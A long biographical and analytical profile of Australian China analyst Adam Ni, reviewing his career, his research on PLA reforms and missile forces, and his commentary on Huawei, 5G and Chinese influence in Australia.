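# Adam Ni: Australian China Analyst and Co-editor of China Neican

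## Education, government work and university posts

Adam Ni (倪凌超) is an Australian analyst of Chinese politics, security and technology. Most readers know him through China Neican, the Chinese affairs newsletter he started in November 2019 with Yun Jiang, a former Australian public servant. By then, military specialists already knew him for his papers on the reform of China's armed forces, several written with political scientist Bates Gill. He has also written about Huawei, Hong Kong and Chinese influence in Australia, and has commented on China for the *New York Times*, Reuters, the *Financial Times* and other outlets.

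Almost everything Ni writes mentions the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China and commands its armed forces, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is the collective name for those forces, although Chinese law also counts the People's Armed Police and the militia among them. Gill, Ni and Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army intelligence officer, explained in the Australian Defence College's *Australian Journal of Defence and Strategic Studies* (2020) that the PLA is a "Party army", whose first loyalty is to the CCP. The promotion or removal of a general is therefore a political event as well as a military one, so studying the PLA also means studying party politics.

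Ni's academic career was mostly at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. The university's College of Asia and the Pacific includes the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, which researches and teaches strategy, defence policy and Asian security, and the Australian Centre on China in the World, which researches contemporary China. The other university in his record is Macquarie, in Sydney, which has a Department of Security Studies and Criminology. Deakin University's *Andrew T H Tan*, a profile of a former professor in that department, ranks it among Australia's largest centres for educating security professionals.

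### Degrees

Ni, in *About Me*, the biography on his personal website, lists three degrees:

- Bachelor of Commerce, University of New South Wales, 2007
- Master of International Law/Master of Diplomacy, Australian National University, 2010
- Master of Research, Macquarie University, 2020

None of these degrees is formally in Chinese studies. The ANU master's is common preparation for foreign policy work in or close to government. By the time of the Macquarie degree, ten years later, he was well into his research career. *The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force* (Gill and Ni, 2019), a full-length study of China's missile service, had already appeared in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*.

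Ni gives neither a title nor a supervisor for his Macquarie thesis. It may have been about Chinese deterrence, since he was giving talks on that subject at the time, but he does not connect the talks to the degree. On 19 June 2019 he spoke at Macquarie on "China's evolving strategic deterrence posture", meaning how China uses its nuclear and other long-range forces to dissuade opponents from attacking. Eight days later he gave a talk on much the same theme at a workshop in Hamburg that Macquarie ran with the University of Hamburg and Fudan University in Shanghai. He also wrote with Gill, a professor in the Macquarie department, but that does not show that Gill supervised him.

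### Government and consulting

Ni worked as a policy adviser to the Australian Government and as a China consultant. His own biography mentions both jobs but gives no years, department or clients. Other people's introductions add very little. Jordan Schneider described Ni and Jiang as two former Australian government officials in an episode of the podcast *ChinaTalk* about coronavirus propaganda and Australia's relations with China. *Adam Ni*, an author profile from the Jamestown Foundation, the Washington institute that publishes the journal *China Brief*, also says he worked in government but doesn't name a department.

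Ni's biographies do not place him in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Department of Defence or the Treasury, so there is no basis for supposing that a job in Defence led him to study the PLA. Jiang, whose career is much better documented, worked in all three during her eight years in the Australian Public Service, according to Policy Forum's *Yun Jiang*.

Ni finished his ANU degrees in 2010, and his first dated post began in June 2017. He gives no account of the seven years between, but most of his advising and consulting probably dates from then. Some of it could be earlier, and some of the consulting could have continued after 2017. It is certain only that by 2020 he was describing both as previous jobs.

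If that reading is right, Ni spent much of his early career close to policy, and his later work seems to reflect this. In 2020 he and Jiang made four submissions to Australian parliamentary committees. In their paper on China's missile force, he and Gill recommend what the United States and its allies should do, as well as analysing the force.

### University posts, 2017 to 2020

Ni gives month-by-month dates for his research posts:

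| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to June 2018 | China researcher | Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, ANU, Canberra |
| July 2018 to June 2019 | Visiting fellow | Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, ANU, Canberra |
| From January 2019 | China researcher | Department of Security Studies and Criminology, Macquarie University, Sydney |
| June to July 2019 | Visiting fellow | Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, University of Hamburg |
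| November to December 2019 | Visiting scholar | Institute of International Relations, National Chengchi University, Taipei |
| From March 2020 | Senior research officer | College of Asia and the Pacific, ANU, Canberra |

Ni's website lists the two posts without an end date as running to "now", but that "now" is 2020, so the site is years out of date as a guide to his present job. The newest item in *Publications* is a submission on Australia's Foreign Relations Bill that he and Jiang made to a Senate committee, dated 23 September 2020.

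At least one of the two posts has very likely ended. The Jamestown Foundation says Ni "previously" worked at the Australian Centre on China in the World, which is part of the College of Asia and the Pacific, so this is probably the senior research officer job under a more specific name. The end of the Macquarie affiliation is harder to date. Ni took his degree there in 2020 and lists no separate period of study, so he may have used "China researcher" to describe his time as a research student. If so, the affiliation would have ended at about the time he graduated.

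Almost all of this chronology comes from Ni himself, but other organisations' notices mostly agree with it. *China's Options Towards the (Re)emerging Quadrilateral Security Dialogue* (Ni, March 2018) lists him in its author note as a researcher at the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, as does the Lowy Institute's *Panel Discussion*, a notice for a public event in Sydney that May on Chinese influence in Australia. The one small mismatch is in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*, an extract from the 2019 paper with Gill, which still lists him as a researcher at the centre, although by his own dates he had been a visiting fellow since the previous July. Author notes often lag behind a change of title, and both posts were at the same institution.

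A visiting fellowship usually brings an affiliation and a desk but no salary. Ni's *Public Talks & Activities* lists eight appearances during his fellowship, between August and November 2018. He spoke on military reform to the Australian Army Research Centre, took part in the Jamestown Foundation's annual conference on China's defence in Washington, and appeared at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in Sydney. He also spoke twice about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in the month when the Australian government barred it from the country's 5G mobile networks.

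For the first half of 2019, Ni was affiliated with both ANU and Macquarie. That June he gave a talk on China and the INF Treaty at a peace and arms control research institute in Hamburg. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. China never joined and had built up a large stock of such missiles, and the United States was weeks away from leaving the treaty when Ni spoke. A week later he presented a conference paper in Leiden, in the Netherlands, on military modernisation and the CCP's "United Front" work, its effort to win over people and groups outside the party.

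He discussed the United Front again on 1 November 2019, at a workshop at National Chengchi University in Taipei, and stayed on as a visiting scholar at its Institute of International Relations. China Neican started that month. In February 2020 he spoke in Singapore about how the PLA recruits and manages its civilian staff, and in March he took up the post at the College of Asia and the Pacific.

By the middle of that year, Ni was giving his university posts less prominence when he presented himself. The contributor note in the Australian Defence College's journal mentions neither university and identifies him as director of the China Policy Centre, an independent non-profit research organisation in Canberra, and editor of the China Story blog. In August 2020, *Neican*, Jiang and Ni's column on that blog, also described them as "from the China Policy Centre". On the home page of his website,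 Ni mentions his two university affiliations only in the last line of the introduction.

This makes some sense, since his posts had been research jobs and visiting positions, some only two months long, and none was a lectureship or professorship. Ni lists no doctorate. His reputation came from his published work, much of which appeared in places where academic rank matters little.

### The route into China analysis

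Ni does not explain in his biography or author notes how he came to study China, so any account of it relies on the order in which he did things.

Ni began as a generalist and later specialised. He started in commerce, then moved to law and diplomacy, and then to advisory work. When he arrived at ANU, his author notes listed his interests broadly as China's foreign and security policy. By 2020 he described his research focus as military reform and modernisation, military strategy, and relations between the party and the armed forces.

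Ni's public record also begins with his change of job in 2017. His publication list, which he labels complete, has nothing from before July 2017, the month after he joined the Strategic and Defence Studies Centre. This may be partly because Australian public servants face limits on what they may say publicly about policy, though that would not explain any years he spent as a consultant. He published three articles that July and had published sixteen items by the end of June 2018. Ten of the sixteen deal with the armed forces or the defence industry, so he specialised in defence almost from the start.

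He also knew Chinese. Two of the articles on his list are in Chinese, both for the outlet *Kan Zhongguo* (看中国). The language matters more in this field than in many others because the PLA's newspaper and much of its writing on doctrine are in Chinese, and a researcher who has to wait for translations misses most of the evidence.

The PLA began its most extensive reorganisation since the 1950s at the end of 2015. When Ni started at ANU eighteen months later, new commands and services were still taking shape, and a newcomer could find subjects that established scholars had not yet covered. His first listed article, published in *The Diplomat* on 15 July 2017, was about why China was cutting the size of its army.

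## Research on China's military reforms, 2017 to 2020

The army cuts in Ni's first article were part of the reorganisation that Xi Jinping launched on 31 December 2015. Xi, the CCP's general secretary, also chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA. The PLA had gone through ten major restructurings between 1949 and 2013. Chinese planners had wanted much of this one since the 1980s and 1990s, but Xi went a good deal further than his predecessors.

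Gill, Ni and Blasko describe the changes in their 2020 paper. Xi abolished the four general departments, army-dominated headquarters that stood between the CMC and the rest of the armed forces. Most of their work moved to 15 offices directly under the commission. Five theatre commands replaced seven military regions. Theatre commanders now lead operations with units from several services, while the service headquarters recruit, train and equip those units. The PLA also shed 300,000 people, half of them officers. From April 2017 the changes extended from the headquarters to the fighting units, and nearly every unit had to reorganise.

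Ni and his co-authors write that the reforms were meant to tighten political control and to improve joint operations, in which several services fight as one force. Logan had already named both goals in *PLA Reforms and China's Nuclear Forces* (2016). Distinguishing them is useful because a reform can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Ni's main partner in this work was Gill, who held a chair in Asia-Pacific security studies at Macquarie. The Jamestown Foundation's biography, *Bates Gill*, describes his 30-year career as a scholar, policy adviser and "institution-builder", and he had directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Gill and Ni first published together in October 2017, just before a party congress. They expected Xi to keep tightening political control over the PLA while demanding more capability and professionalism from it, which was a fairly safe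 forecast. They took more risks in their later papers by examining particular forces and how well those forces worked.

### The Rocket Force

The first of these was China Brief's *China's New Missile Force*, a two-part article of August and September 2018. Ni and Gill offered three reasons why Xi had turned the Second Artillery Force into the PLA Rocket Force:

- The old force already organised, equipped and controlled its own units much as the army, navy and air force did, so the new title made an existing arrangement official.
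- Missiles had become more important to Chinese strategy, both nuclear and conventional.
- The reform was redefining what a service does, and the missile force needed a place in the new scheme.

They also noted that the promotion changed little about the Rocket Force's formal status. It got its own uniform and flag, but its bureaucratic grade, already level with the other services, did not change.

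China's Rocket Force has a nuclear task and a conventional one. The nuclear task is to deter an attack on China by making retaliation believable. This requires enough missiles to survive a first strike, which is why Ni and Gill paid so much attention to solid-fuelled missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder to find than fixed ones. The conventional task is to hit an enemy's command posts, air defences, supply systems and other valuable targets at medium and long range. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can do either job and can also strike large ships. That gives Chinese commanders more options, but it is also dangerous because an opponent watching a DF-26 launcher move cannot easily tell which kind of warhead it carries.

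In their longer Rocket Force paper of January 2019, Ni and Gill treated deterrence as central. Ni's publication list gives the subtitle as "reshaping China's approach to strategic deterrence". They still held that view in 2020, when they wrote with Blasko that better missiles had given Beijing new means of coercion as well as a more credible nuclear deterrent.

Ni and Gill correctly forecast heavy investment in the force. The Rocket Force grew by more than 33% between 2017 and 2019 and added ten brigades, according to *Commanders Toolkit PLARF*, a set of briefing slides from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The institute counts it among the winners of the reform, partly because it "maintained direct control over forces". That is in some tension with the third reason Ni and Gill gave, since the services were supposed to stop commanding operations under the new scheme.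 In the 2020 paper, they reported pilot projects, begun in late 2017, to connect missile bases to the theatre commands' information systems. Both accounts could be true, because a theatre commander can share a computer network with a missile base without having the authority to order a launch.

Ni and Gill did less well on the size of the nuclear arsenal. They estimated that China had about 145 warheads in 2006 and 270 in 2017, called the growth "slow but steady", and compared the 2017 figure with an American total of 6,800. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because the American figure includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The bigger problem is that China's arsenal then grew much faster. SIPRI, the source of their 2017 figures, estimated at least 600 Chinese warheads in January 2025. That is an average increase of more than 40 a year since 2017, compared with about 11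 a year before, and most of it came late in the period.

"Slow but steady" was a reasonable description of the decade they were looking at, and few specialists in 2018 expected the expansion that followed. But they had also tied the force's survival mainly to mobility, and the expansion included fixed silos as well. *PLARF*, a profile by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, dates a large programme of new missile silos from 2021. Silos protect an arsenal by giving an attacker too many targets, some of which may be empty.

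A Chinese translation of Part 1, *中共火箭軍發展*, appeared in December 2018 in a journal on the website of Taiwan's defence ministry.

### Missile submarines

Ni wrote alone about China's nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). His chapter "The Future of China's New SSBN Force" appeared in February 2020 in a global survey of undersea deterrence. In an article for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, he wrote that China had begun its SSBN programme in the late 1950s and achieved an operational capability only "in recent years", almost six decades later.

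Such submarines are valuable because they can retaliate even if an enemy destroys every launcher on land. China's Jin-class boats offered only part of that protection in 2020, because they were noisy by American standards and their JL-2 missiles could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. To threaten most American cities, they would have had to sail into the open Pacific. US officials have said since late 2022 that the submarines carry the longer-range JL-3, which lets them stay closer to China, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them. Range is now much less of a problem, but the boats are still fairly easy to hear.

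### The Strategic Support Force

*The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force* (Ni and Gill, May 2019) examines the most secretive product of the reform. According to Ni and Gill, the force had two missions. The first was to supply the rest of the PLA with communications, navigation, intelligence and surveillance, and to protect military networks. The second was to fight in its own right, through attacks on satellites and computer networks, psychological operations and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radio.

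Two departments did most of this. The Space Systems Department ran the launch centres, the satellite tracking stations and ships, military satellite communications and reconnaissance from orbit. It apparently oversaw China's astronauts too. The Network Systems Department grew out of the old General Staff office for signals intelligence and cyber espionage, and took over most of that office's 12 bureaus. It also gained some electronic warfare brigades and a base that specialised in psychological operations. Ni and Gill thought the main motive was to bring these scattered capabilities into one organisation so they would work together and cost less to run.

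The update is mostly a directory of commanders, departments, unit numbers and grades, and its value depends on the evidence behind each entry. Ni and Gill compiled it from state media, university notices, local government pages and earlier American research. Its account of how space and network forces divide their work comes from *China's Strategic Support Force* by Costello and McReynolds (2019), first published in 2018. Some other entries rest on Baidu's user-written encyclopaedia or its question-and-answer site. Among the update's slips, the table lists one general, Chai Shaoliang, as political commissar of the network department, while the text below it lists him as political commissar of the space department. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported part of the research.

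CASI, the US Air Force institute, still included the directory in its readings for *Commanders Toolkit PLA Space*, alongside material from as late as 2022.

Ni and Gill described the Strategic Support Force as "still a force in transition" and predicted further changes to its structure. Xi dissolved it in April 2024. An Aerospace Force and a Cyberspace Force took over its space and network work, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the PLA's own networks. All three report directly to the CMC.

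Ni and Gill did not predict the 2024 split in the update, but one of their observations looks good in hindsight. They pointed out that the space and network departments had the same grade as the Staff Department, which was unusual, and inferred that both probably reported straight to the force's headquarters. The two departments were already close to being separate organisations, and the 2024 split divided the force along that line. The split also counts against the efficiency gains that Ni and Gill took to be the purpose of the merger, since eight years was enough time for those to appear and Xi evidently preferred to control the parts himself.

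### Strengths and weaknesses

The title of an article Ni wrote for the PLA's birthday on 1 August 2018, "Stronger but with enduring weaknesses", sums up his general view of the force. He conceded that China had a lot to be proud of, but complained of the media's "self-congratulatory cacophony". Zhang Jian began from the same anniversary in *Towards A 'World Class' Military*, a chapter on The China Story website, and also weighed the PLA's achievements against its problems. Specialists commonly saw both strengths and weaknesses, but differed over the balance. The 2016 issue of *Joint Force Quarterly* that carried Logan's article also had an "optimistic take" on the reforms by Michael Chase and Jeffrey Engstrom and a "pessimistic take" by Roger Cliff.

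Gill and Ni leaned towards an optimistic view of the reforms' long-term results. In *China's Sweeping Military Reforms* (*Security Challenges*, 2019), they described the PLA that Xi wanted to leave behind as "bloated, untested and corrupt" and expected successful reform to produce a far more capable force. They called the changes the most sweeping in the PLA's history. Writing with Blasko a year later, they made the more defensible claim that the changes were the most extensive since the 1950s.

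Blasko had specialised in China during his 23 years in the US Army, and in February 2019 had testified to a US congressional commission on the PLA's weaknesses. His influence shows in the best part of the 2020 paper, a guide to the slogans Chinese leaders use to criticise their own forces. "Peace disease" means training carelessly because nobody expects a war. The "five incapables" are officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. One of the "three whethers" is whether the party can keep absolute control of the PLA. China made a similar admission to foreign readers in its 2019 defence white paper, which said that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

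How much weight can slogans bear? Party leaders have reasons to exaggerate faults, since a worried officer trains harder and is easier to discipline. They are good evidence of what Xi worries about and weaker evidence of how the PLA would fight. Gill, Ni and Blasko checked them against reports from individual exercises and found problems in every service:

| Force | Size or progress by 2020 | Weaknesses |
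|---|---|---|
| Army | Less than half of a 2 million-strong PLA; battalions gained their own staffs | Too few qualified officers and sergeants for the new staff jobs |
| Navy | Anti-ship weapons as good as or better than those of many possible opponents | Carrier aviation, anti-submarine warfare and long-range air defence still developing |
| Air Force | Over 2,500 aircraft, 1,700 of them combat aircraft | More than half of fighters and bombers were older models; little airlift or refuelling; scripted exercises |
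| Rocket Force | Ten "Heaven Sword" exercises a year | Shortage of junior commanders, sergeants and technicians |
| Strategic Support Force | 20 field exercises with other services in its first year | Shortage of skilled people; units unused to working together |

They also estimated that about 70% of the PLA's combat force still had the main job of defending China's land and nearby seas, and that 30% to 50% of its equipment used old technology. They cite no source for either figure, so both are best read as the judgement of three people who knew the subject well.

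Before the reforms, Chinese army battalion commanders carried out plans drawn up by a regiment or brigade. Under the new system they were to fight independently, with infantry, tanks, artillery and other specialists under them, so they needed staffs of their own. The obvious recruits were experienced officers and sergeants in companies and platoons, but there weren't enough of them. Large exercises became rarer while units relearned the basics. Gill, Ni and Blasko thought it nearly certain that most units had become less ready for war in the short term, and that the leadership had accepted this for the sake of later improvement.

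### The advice to Australia

Gill, Ni and Blasko thought it prudent for Australia to plan for a far more capable PLA between 2035 and 2050. They wrote that by 2035 it would probably have weapons able to reach Australia, including hypersonic ones, and that Australia should expect more Chinese military activity in the Southwest Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the eastern part of the South China Sea. They wanted the Australian government to spend more on understanding the PLA, and to work with the United States and other allies on defensive and offensive systems against missiles, cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and disinformation. They warned that China would respond with diplomatic and economic pressure.

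Defence Connect, an Australian defence trade publication, discussed the paper in *Responding to Beijing's growing might requires a considered Australian response*, soon after the government announced its 2020 defence plans. The paper's forecast about the Southwest Pacific had an early test in February 2025, when a Chinese naval task group held live-fire drills in the Tasman Sea, between Australia and New Zealand, and airlines had to divert flights. The group then sailed around much of Australia. In 2020 the three authors had described the PLA as capable of sending only "occasional surface task forces" that far. A single voyage by three ships is consistent with that description, but it suggests that Australian planners had less time than a 2035 date might imply.

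### The purges since 2023

In December 2017, Ni wrote about military corruption in an article on the death of Zhang Yang, a general who killed himself while under investigation. The 2020 paper used figures from this article: Xi had purged more than 100 senior officers, and the PLA had disciplined 13,000 in all. Xi had also replaced the heads of all four services in 2017. Gill, Ni and Blasko wrote that he had filled the CMC with allies while cutting it from eleven members to eight, though the new commission in fact had seven. They saw this as a further consolidation of his control, but added that corruption was still a problem.

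Corruption was a bigger problem than Ni and Gill allowed for, especially in the Rocket Force. In Part 1 of their 2018 article, they had located the force's difficulties in its missiles, command systems, training and supply of talent, but had not listed corruption. In July 2023 Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with outsiders from the navy and air force. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post that October. Two years later the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Houbin, the naval officer whom Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, which left Xi with one other active member of the commission.

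Gill and Ni correctly forecast in 2017 that Xi would keep tightening political control. The claim that he secured the PLA by promoting allies looks weaker, because many of the officers removed since 2023 were his own appointees. Xi can evidently dismiss any general, but he has had trouble finding ones he trusts. The remaining officers also have good reason to avoid risks and wait for orders, the habits that complaints about the "five incapables" were meant to correct.

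Specialists are still working on the problems that Ni and his co-authors described. *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), a volume from the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, came out of a conference where participants asked how worries about corruption and talent affect the party's own view of the PLA's progress. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force* lists the commander's post as vacant.

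## Commentary on technology, Huawei and Chinese influence, 2017 to 2019

While writing about missiles and command structures for specialist journals, Ni also wrote short articles for general readers, several of them about technology. The first, *China Reveals New Military Technology Agency*, appeared in The Diplomat on 28 July 2017. China's state broadcaster had just disclosed in a documentary that the PLA had a Military Science Research Steering Committee reporting directly to the CMC. China had modelled the committee on the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the United States set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

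The model is significant because DARPA has no laboratories of its own and instead pays universities and companies to try things that may well fail. It helped develop the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. Beijing had published very little about what its committee would do, and Ni acknowledged that he was guessing. He thought the committee might identify promising projects early, set priorities for military researchers, or deepen "civil-military integration", the effort to enlist private companies in modernising the PLA.

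Ni returned to the subject in early 2018. He published "Superweaponising China's defence industry" on 24 February in East Asia Forum, an ANU policy website. Ten days later he published *China's quest for techno-military supremacy* (2018) in The Conversation, where academics write for the general public. Ni wrote that Xi wanted China to have the world's most powerful armed forces by 2050 and might well succeed.

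According to Ni, Chinese organisations acquired much of the country's technology from abroad by buying foreign companies, hiring foreign talent, reverse-engineering Western products and stealing. He cited a security analysis according to which the PLA took confidential data from more than 140 organisations between 2006 and 2013. At home, the state could subsidise chosen sectors, shut out competitors and disregard privacy in ways that many democracies could not. Research and development spending also rose 70.9% between 2012 and 2017, to ¥1.76 trillion.

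Ni moved from there to the PLA rather quickly. He wrote that Beijing "leverages civilian technology for its military" and that Xi had created a commission under his own leadership to oversee the work. But his example of a successful civilian sector was the internet industry, with Tencent and Alibaba, which explains little about how weapons are built. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports that universities, national laboratories and private technology firms now contribute research and components, while the big state-owned defence groups remain the prime contractors and assemble the complex systems. Ni was right about the direction, but the state-owned groups have kept more of the work than talk of private-sector help might suggest.

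He picked out a few technologies, with mixed results:

- **Hypersonic missiles.** China was developing the DF-ZF, a glide vehicle that a rocket carries up and releases, and which can then manoeuvre at very high speed towards its target. Ni worried that such weapons would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. He thought an operational one was "still years away". China paraded the DF-17, the missile that carries the DF-ZF, in October 2019.
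- **Quantum technology.** China had launched the first quantum satellite in 2016 and planned a ¥76 billion research centre. Ni expected almost unbreakable military communications and great code-breaking power. He also wrote that quantum technology transmits information in a fraction of the usual time, which is wrong. The attraction of quantum communication is that it exposes eavesdroppers.
- **Railguns.** These fire projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. After photographs appeared of what looked like one on a Chinese ship, Ni wrote that China might soon be the first to test such a gun at sea. Japan has the first announced firing, according to Asia Times' *Japan's railgun takes the sting out of China's hypersonics*.

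Ni mentioned artificial intelligence only in two lists, one of fields where China was poised to challenge American supremacy "in the coming decades" and one of fields where it was making rapid progress.

### Huawei and 5G

In 2018 the Australian government had to decide whether Huawei could supply equipment for the country's 5G mobile networks. An earlier government had kept the company out of the National Broadband Network in 2012, but 5G was a larger opportunity and worried security officials more. It would connect machines as well as phones, so a failure could disrupt much more than phone calls. The Strategist's *Huawei highlights China's expansion dilemma* treated 5G as critical national infrastructure and noted that public debate had focused on hidden "backdoors" and whether anyone could check Huawei's equipment properly.

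5G also posed an engineering problem. In older networks, an operator could use a supplier it did not fully trust for the masts and radio equipment at the "edge" and keep it away from the "core", which manages the network and its most sensitive data. Mike Burgess, then head of Australia's signals intelligence agency, argued that this no longer worked because "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks" (quoted in a University of Technology Sydney paper, UTS 2022).

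In June 2018 Huawei wrote to members of parliament that official comments about it were "ill-informed and not based on facts", according to Silicon Republic's *Huawei tells Australia's government to get its facts straight on 5G* (2018). On 27 June Huawei's Australian chairman, John Lord, told the National Press Club that Huawei was a private company that would obey Australian law, and that Chinese law had "no legitimacy outside China".

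Ni answered Lord the next day in *Huawei is a test case for Australia*, published in The Conversation. He conceded that Huawei's private ownership "may be technically true", but pointed to the cheap finance, subsidies and diplomatic help that had made it a national champion. He thought Lord's legal argument addressed the wrong question, because the CCP stands above Chinese law and has sometimes broken it, so what a statute requires of Huawei overseas does not settle what the party could demand. Ni accepted that the company had a strong commercial reason not to spy on its customers, but doubted that it could refuse if the party insisted.

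This argument is better than the one about statutes, but it also implies that the party can pressure any large Chinese company. Ni made the same point when he called Huawei a test case for the firms that would follow. He predicted that Australia would "almost certainly" exclude Huawei, that the networks would probably cost more and be worse, and that the risk of espionage would fall. He did not recommend a ban, calling it "a tough question indeed" whether the trade-off was worth it.

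Ni's prediction came true eight weeks later, on 23 August, when the government excluded both Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, as TechCentral's *Australia bans Huawei, ZTE from 5G work* (2018) reported. Ministers named neither company in their statement, but ruled out suppliers likely to face "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government, which is close to Ni's point about a party above the law. Five days after the ban, Ni gave a talk at ANU entitled "Death of Huawei's 5G bid".

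Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister who made the decision, was more certain than Ni. He told the journalist Peter Hartcher, in *Red Zone*, that Huawei "would have to do it" if the party called on it to act against Australia, and that its promise to refuse was laughable. In *Huawei*, the UTS paper that also quotes Burgess, Colin Hawes disputes this view of the company, describing it as employee-owned and run by its senior managers. He argues that private companies have largely co-opted their internal party committees for commercial ends.

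Hawes may well be right about how Huawei runs from day to day, but that doesn't answer Ni or Turnbull, whose claim was about what would happen on the rare occasion when the party badly wanted something from the company. A company can be free of party control in its ordinary business and still be unable to refuse such a demand. Nobody could test this from outside, so Australia had to decide how much to give up for protection against an event that might never happen.

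Colin Heseltine, a former Australian diplomat, complained instead that Western governments were trying to contain China and would not admit it (*In a war against Huawei, we are the likely losers*, 2018). In *Huawei has ended a national illusion*, McGregor agreed that excluding Huawei was costly, but concluded that Australia had been choosing between its security and its economic interests all along. Ni's view was closer to McGregor's.

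On 30 January 2019, Ni turned to a different danger in "Australia a potential target in US-China fight over Huawei", published by ABC News, the public broadcaster's news service. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States. *The Huawei Arrests and Implications for Australia*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how fiercely Chinese officials attacked Canada for the arrest. American prosecutors had then announced charges against Huawei itself. Australia's 5G decision was five months old, and the remaining worry was its consequences for Australia. With trade between Australia and China worth more than A$100 billion a year, Asia Times (2019) also asked whether Beijing would retaliate.

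An opinion article from UTS (2019) argued that Australia should have excluded Huawei at the same time as other American allies instead of ahead of them, and with less publicity, as Japan had done. The article also noted that Australian wine had just begun to enter China free of tariffs. Less than two years later, China imposed duties of up to 212% on the wine and restricted imports of Australian barley, coal and other goods. The Huawei exclusion was one of fourteen grievances that the Chinese embassy listed in November 2020. Ni's warning had been fair, although Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus had done more to provoke the trade measures.

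### The open letters of 2018

Three months before the Huawei article, Ni took a side in a dispute among Australia's China scholars. The government had proposed new laws against espionage and foreign interference (covert, deceptive or coercive action by a foreign state in another country's politics or society). On 19 March 2018, 30 scholars organised by the historian David Brophy asked parliament to withdraw the draft legislation until the public had been properly consulted. Policy Forum (2018) published their submission as an open letter a week later.

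Ni did not sign it. He was one of the first 35 signatories of the reply, which Policy Forum dated 27 March. (His own website has 27 May, but the entry sits beside his March articles, so this is probably a typing error.) Two sets of experts, looking at much the same events, had reached these positions:

| Issue | First letter | Second letter, signed by Ni |
|---|---|---|
| The new laws | Withdraw the drafts; they would make it a crime merely to receive some information | Australia needs laws suited to the times; signatories differ on how far to amend the drafts |
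| What the CCP is doing | No evidence that China aims to compromise Australian sovereignty | Some CCP activities are unacceptable interference; ten kinds need watching |
| Racism | Media coverage is creating a "racialised narrative" of a vast conspiracy | Racism exists at the fringes but does not drive the debate |
| Threats to free speech | Suspicion discourages Chinese Australians from speaking | The CCP intimidates Chinese Australians and interferes with academic freedom |

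The ten activities included spying, election interference, control of Chinese-language media, monitoring of students and covertly organised rallies. Feng Chongyi, a signatory whom Chinese authorities had detained and questioned for more than a week in 2017, told SBS, another Australian public broadcaster, that many academics censored themselves for fear of losing visas or Chinese partners. Ni's comment was milder. SBS News' *Chinese interference in Australia is real, racism not the issue, academics warn* reported that he accepted that some of the debate was alarmist and racist at the margins, but insisted that minorities, including Chinese Australians, needed protection from foreign governments.

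His signature does not show that he supported the bills. The second group of signatories wrote only that they "recognise the concern" that existing laws were insufficient. Times Higher Education's *China syndrome* (2018) made them seem more supportive of the bills by quoting them as saying outright that the laws "are not sufficient".

Andrew Chubb, who had signed the first letter, thought the two camps agreed on most things. In *When it comes to China's influence on Australia, beware of sweeping statements*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that both wanted an informed debate, opposed racism and accepted penalties where the evidence was clear. They disagreed partly over the meaning of "sovereignty". China was not threatening Australia's sovereignty if the word means legal authority over territory, but had already violated it if the word also covers Chinese police secretly pursuing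 a fugitive in Australia, as happened in 2015. Chubb objected to putting spying, lobbying and student activism under one label, since each needs a different response. He wrote that he knew of nobody who had signed both letters, but at least one person, Sally Sargeson of ANU, is on both published lists.

Others on his side were less conciliatory. Chey (2018), a signatory and former diplomat, defended the warning that people were treating any positive comment about China as Beijing's propaganda. The second group had written that the CCP used accusations of racism to silence criticism. That is true, but it puts scholars who sincerely worry about racism in an awkward position. When a journalist suggested that such worries might serve a Chinese information campaign, Brophy (2018) replied in *Racism and the China debate* that no serious critic had accused the other side of racist motives. He said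 the question was whether the crackdown would alienate Chinese Australians and make real racism more likely later. The second letter offers no good answer to that beyond its plea to distinguish the party from the people.

Parliament amended the bills and passed them on 28 June 2018, the day Ni's Huawei article appeared. In December 2023, Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman and community leader, became the first person convicted under the interference law.

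Ni called for a broader change of policy in "It's Time to Rethink Australia's Approach to China", which Vision Times published on 16 April 2019. Nine days later, *Kan Zhongguo* ran what appears to be the Chinese version, with a title about the "China challenge" facing Australia. The call fits his earlier public statements that CCP interference was real and that Chinese Australians were among those it harmed. His Huawei article suggests he also wanted the government to consider the economic cost of its precautions. Both outlets are critical of the CCP, so he reached Chinese-speaking readers through media that Beijing did not control, although many of those readers probably already agreed with him.

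### The press and Hong Kong

Other outlets republished Ni's articles. The Conversation allows this without charge, and in March 2018 Asia Times reprinted Ni's *China's quest for techno-military supremacy*. *The National Interest*, an American foreign policy magazine, also carried the piece.

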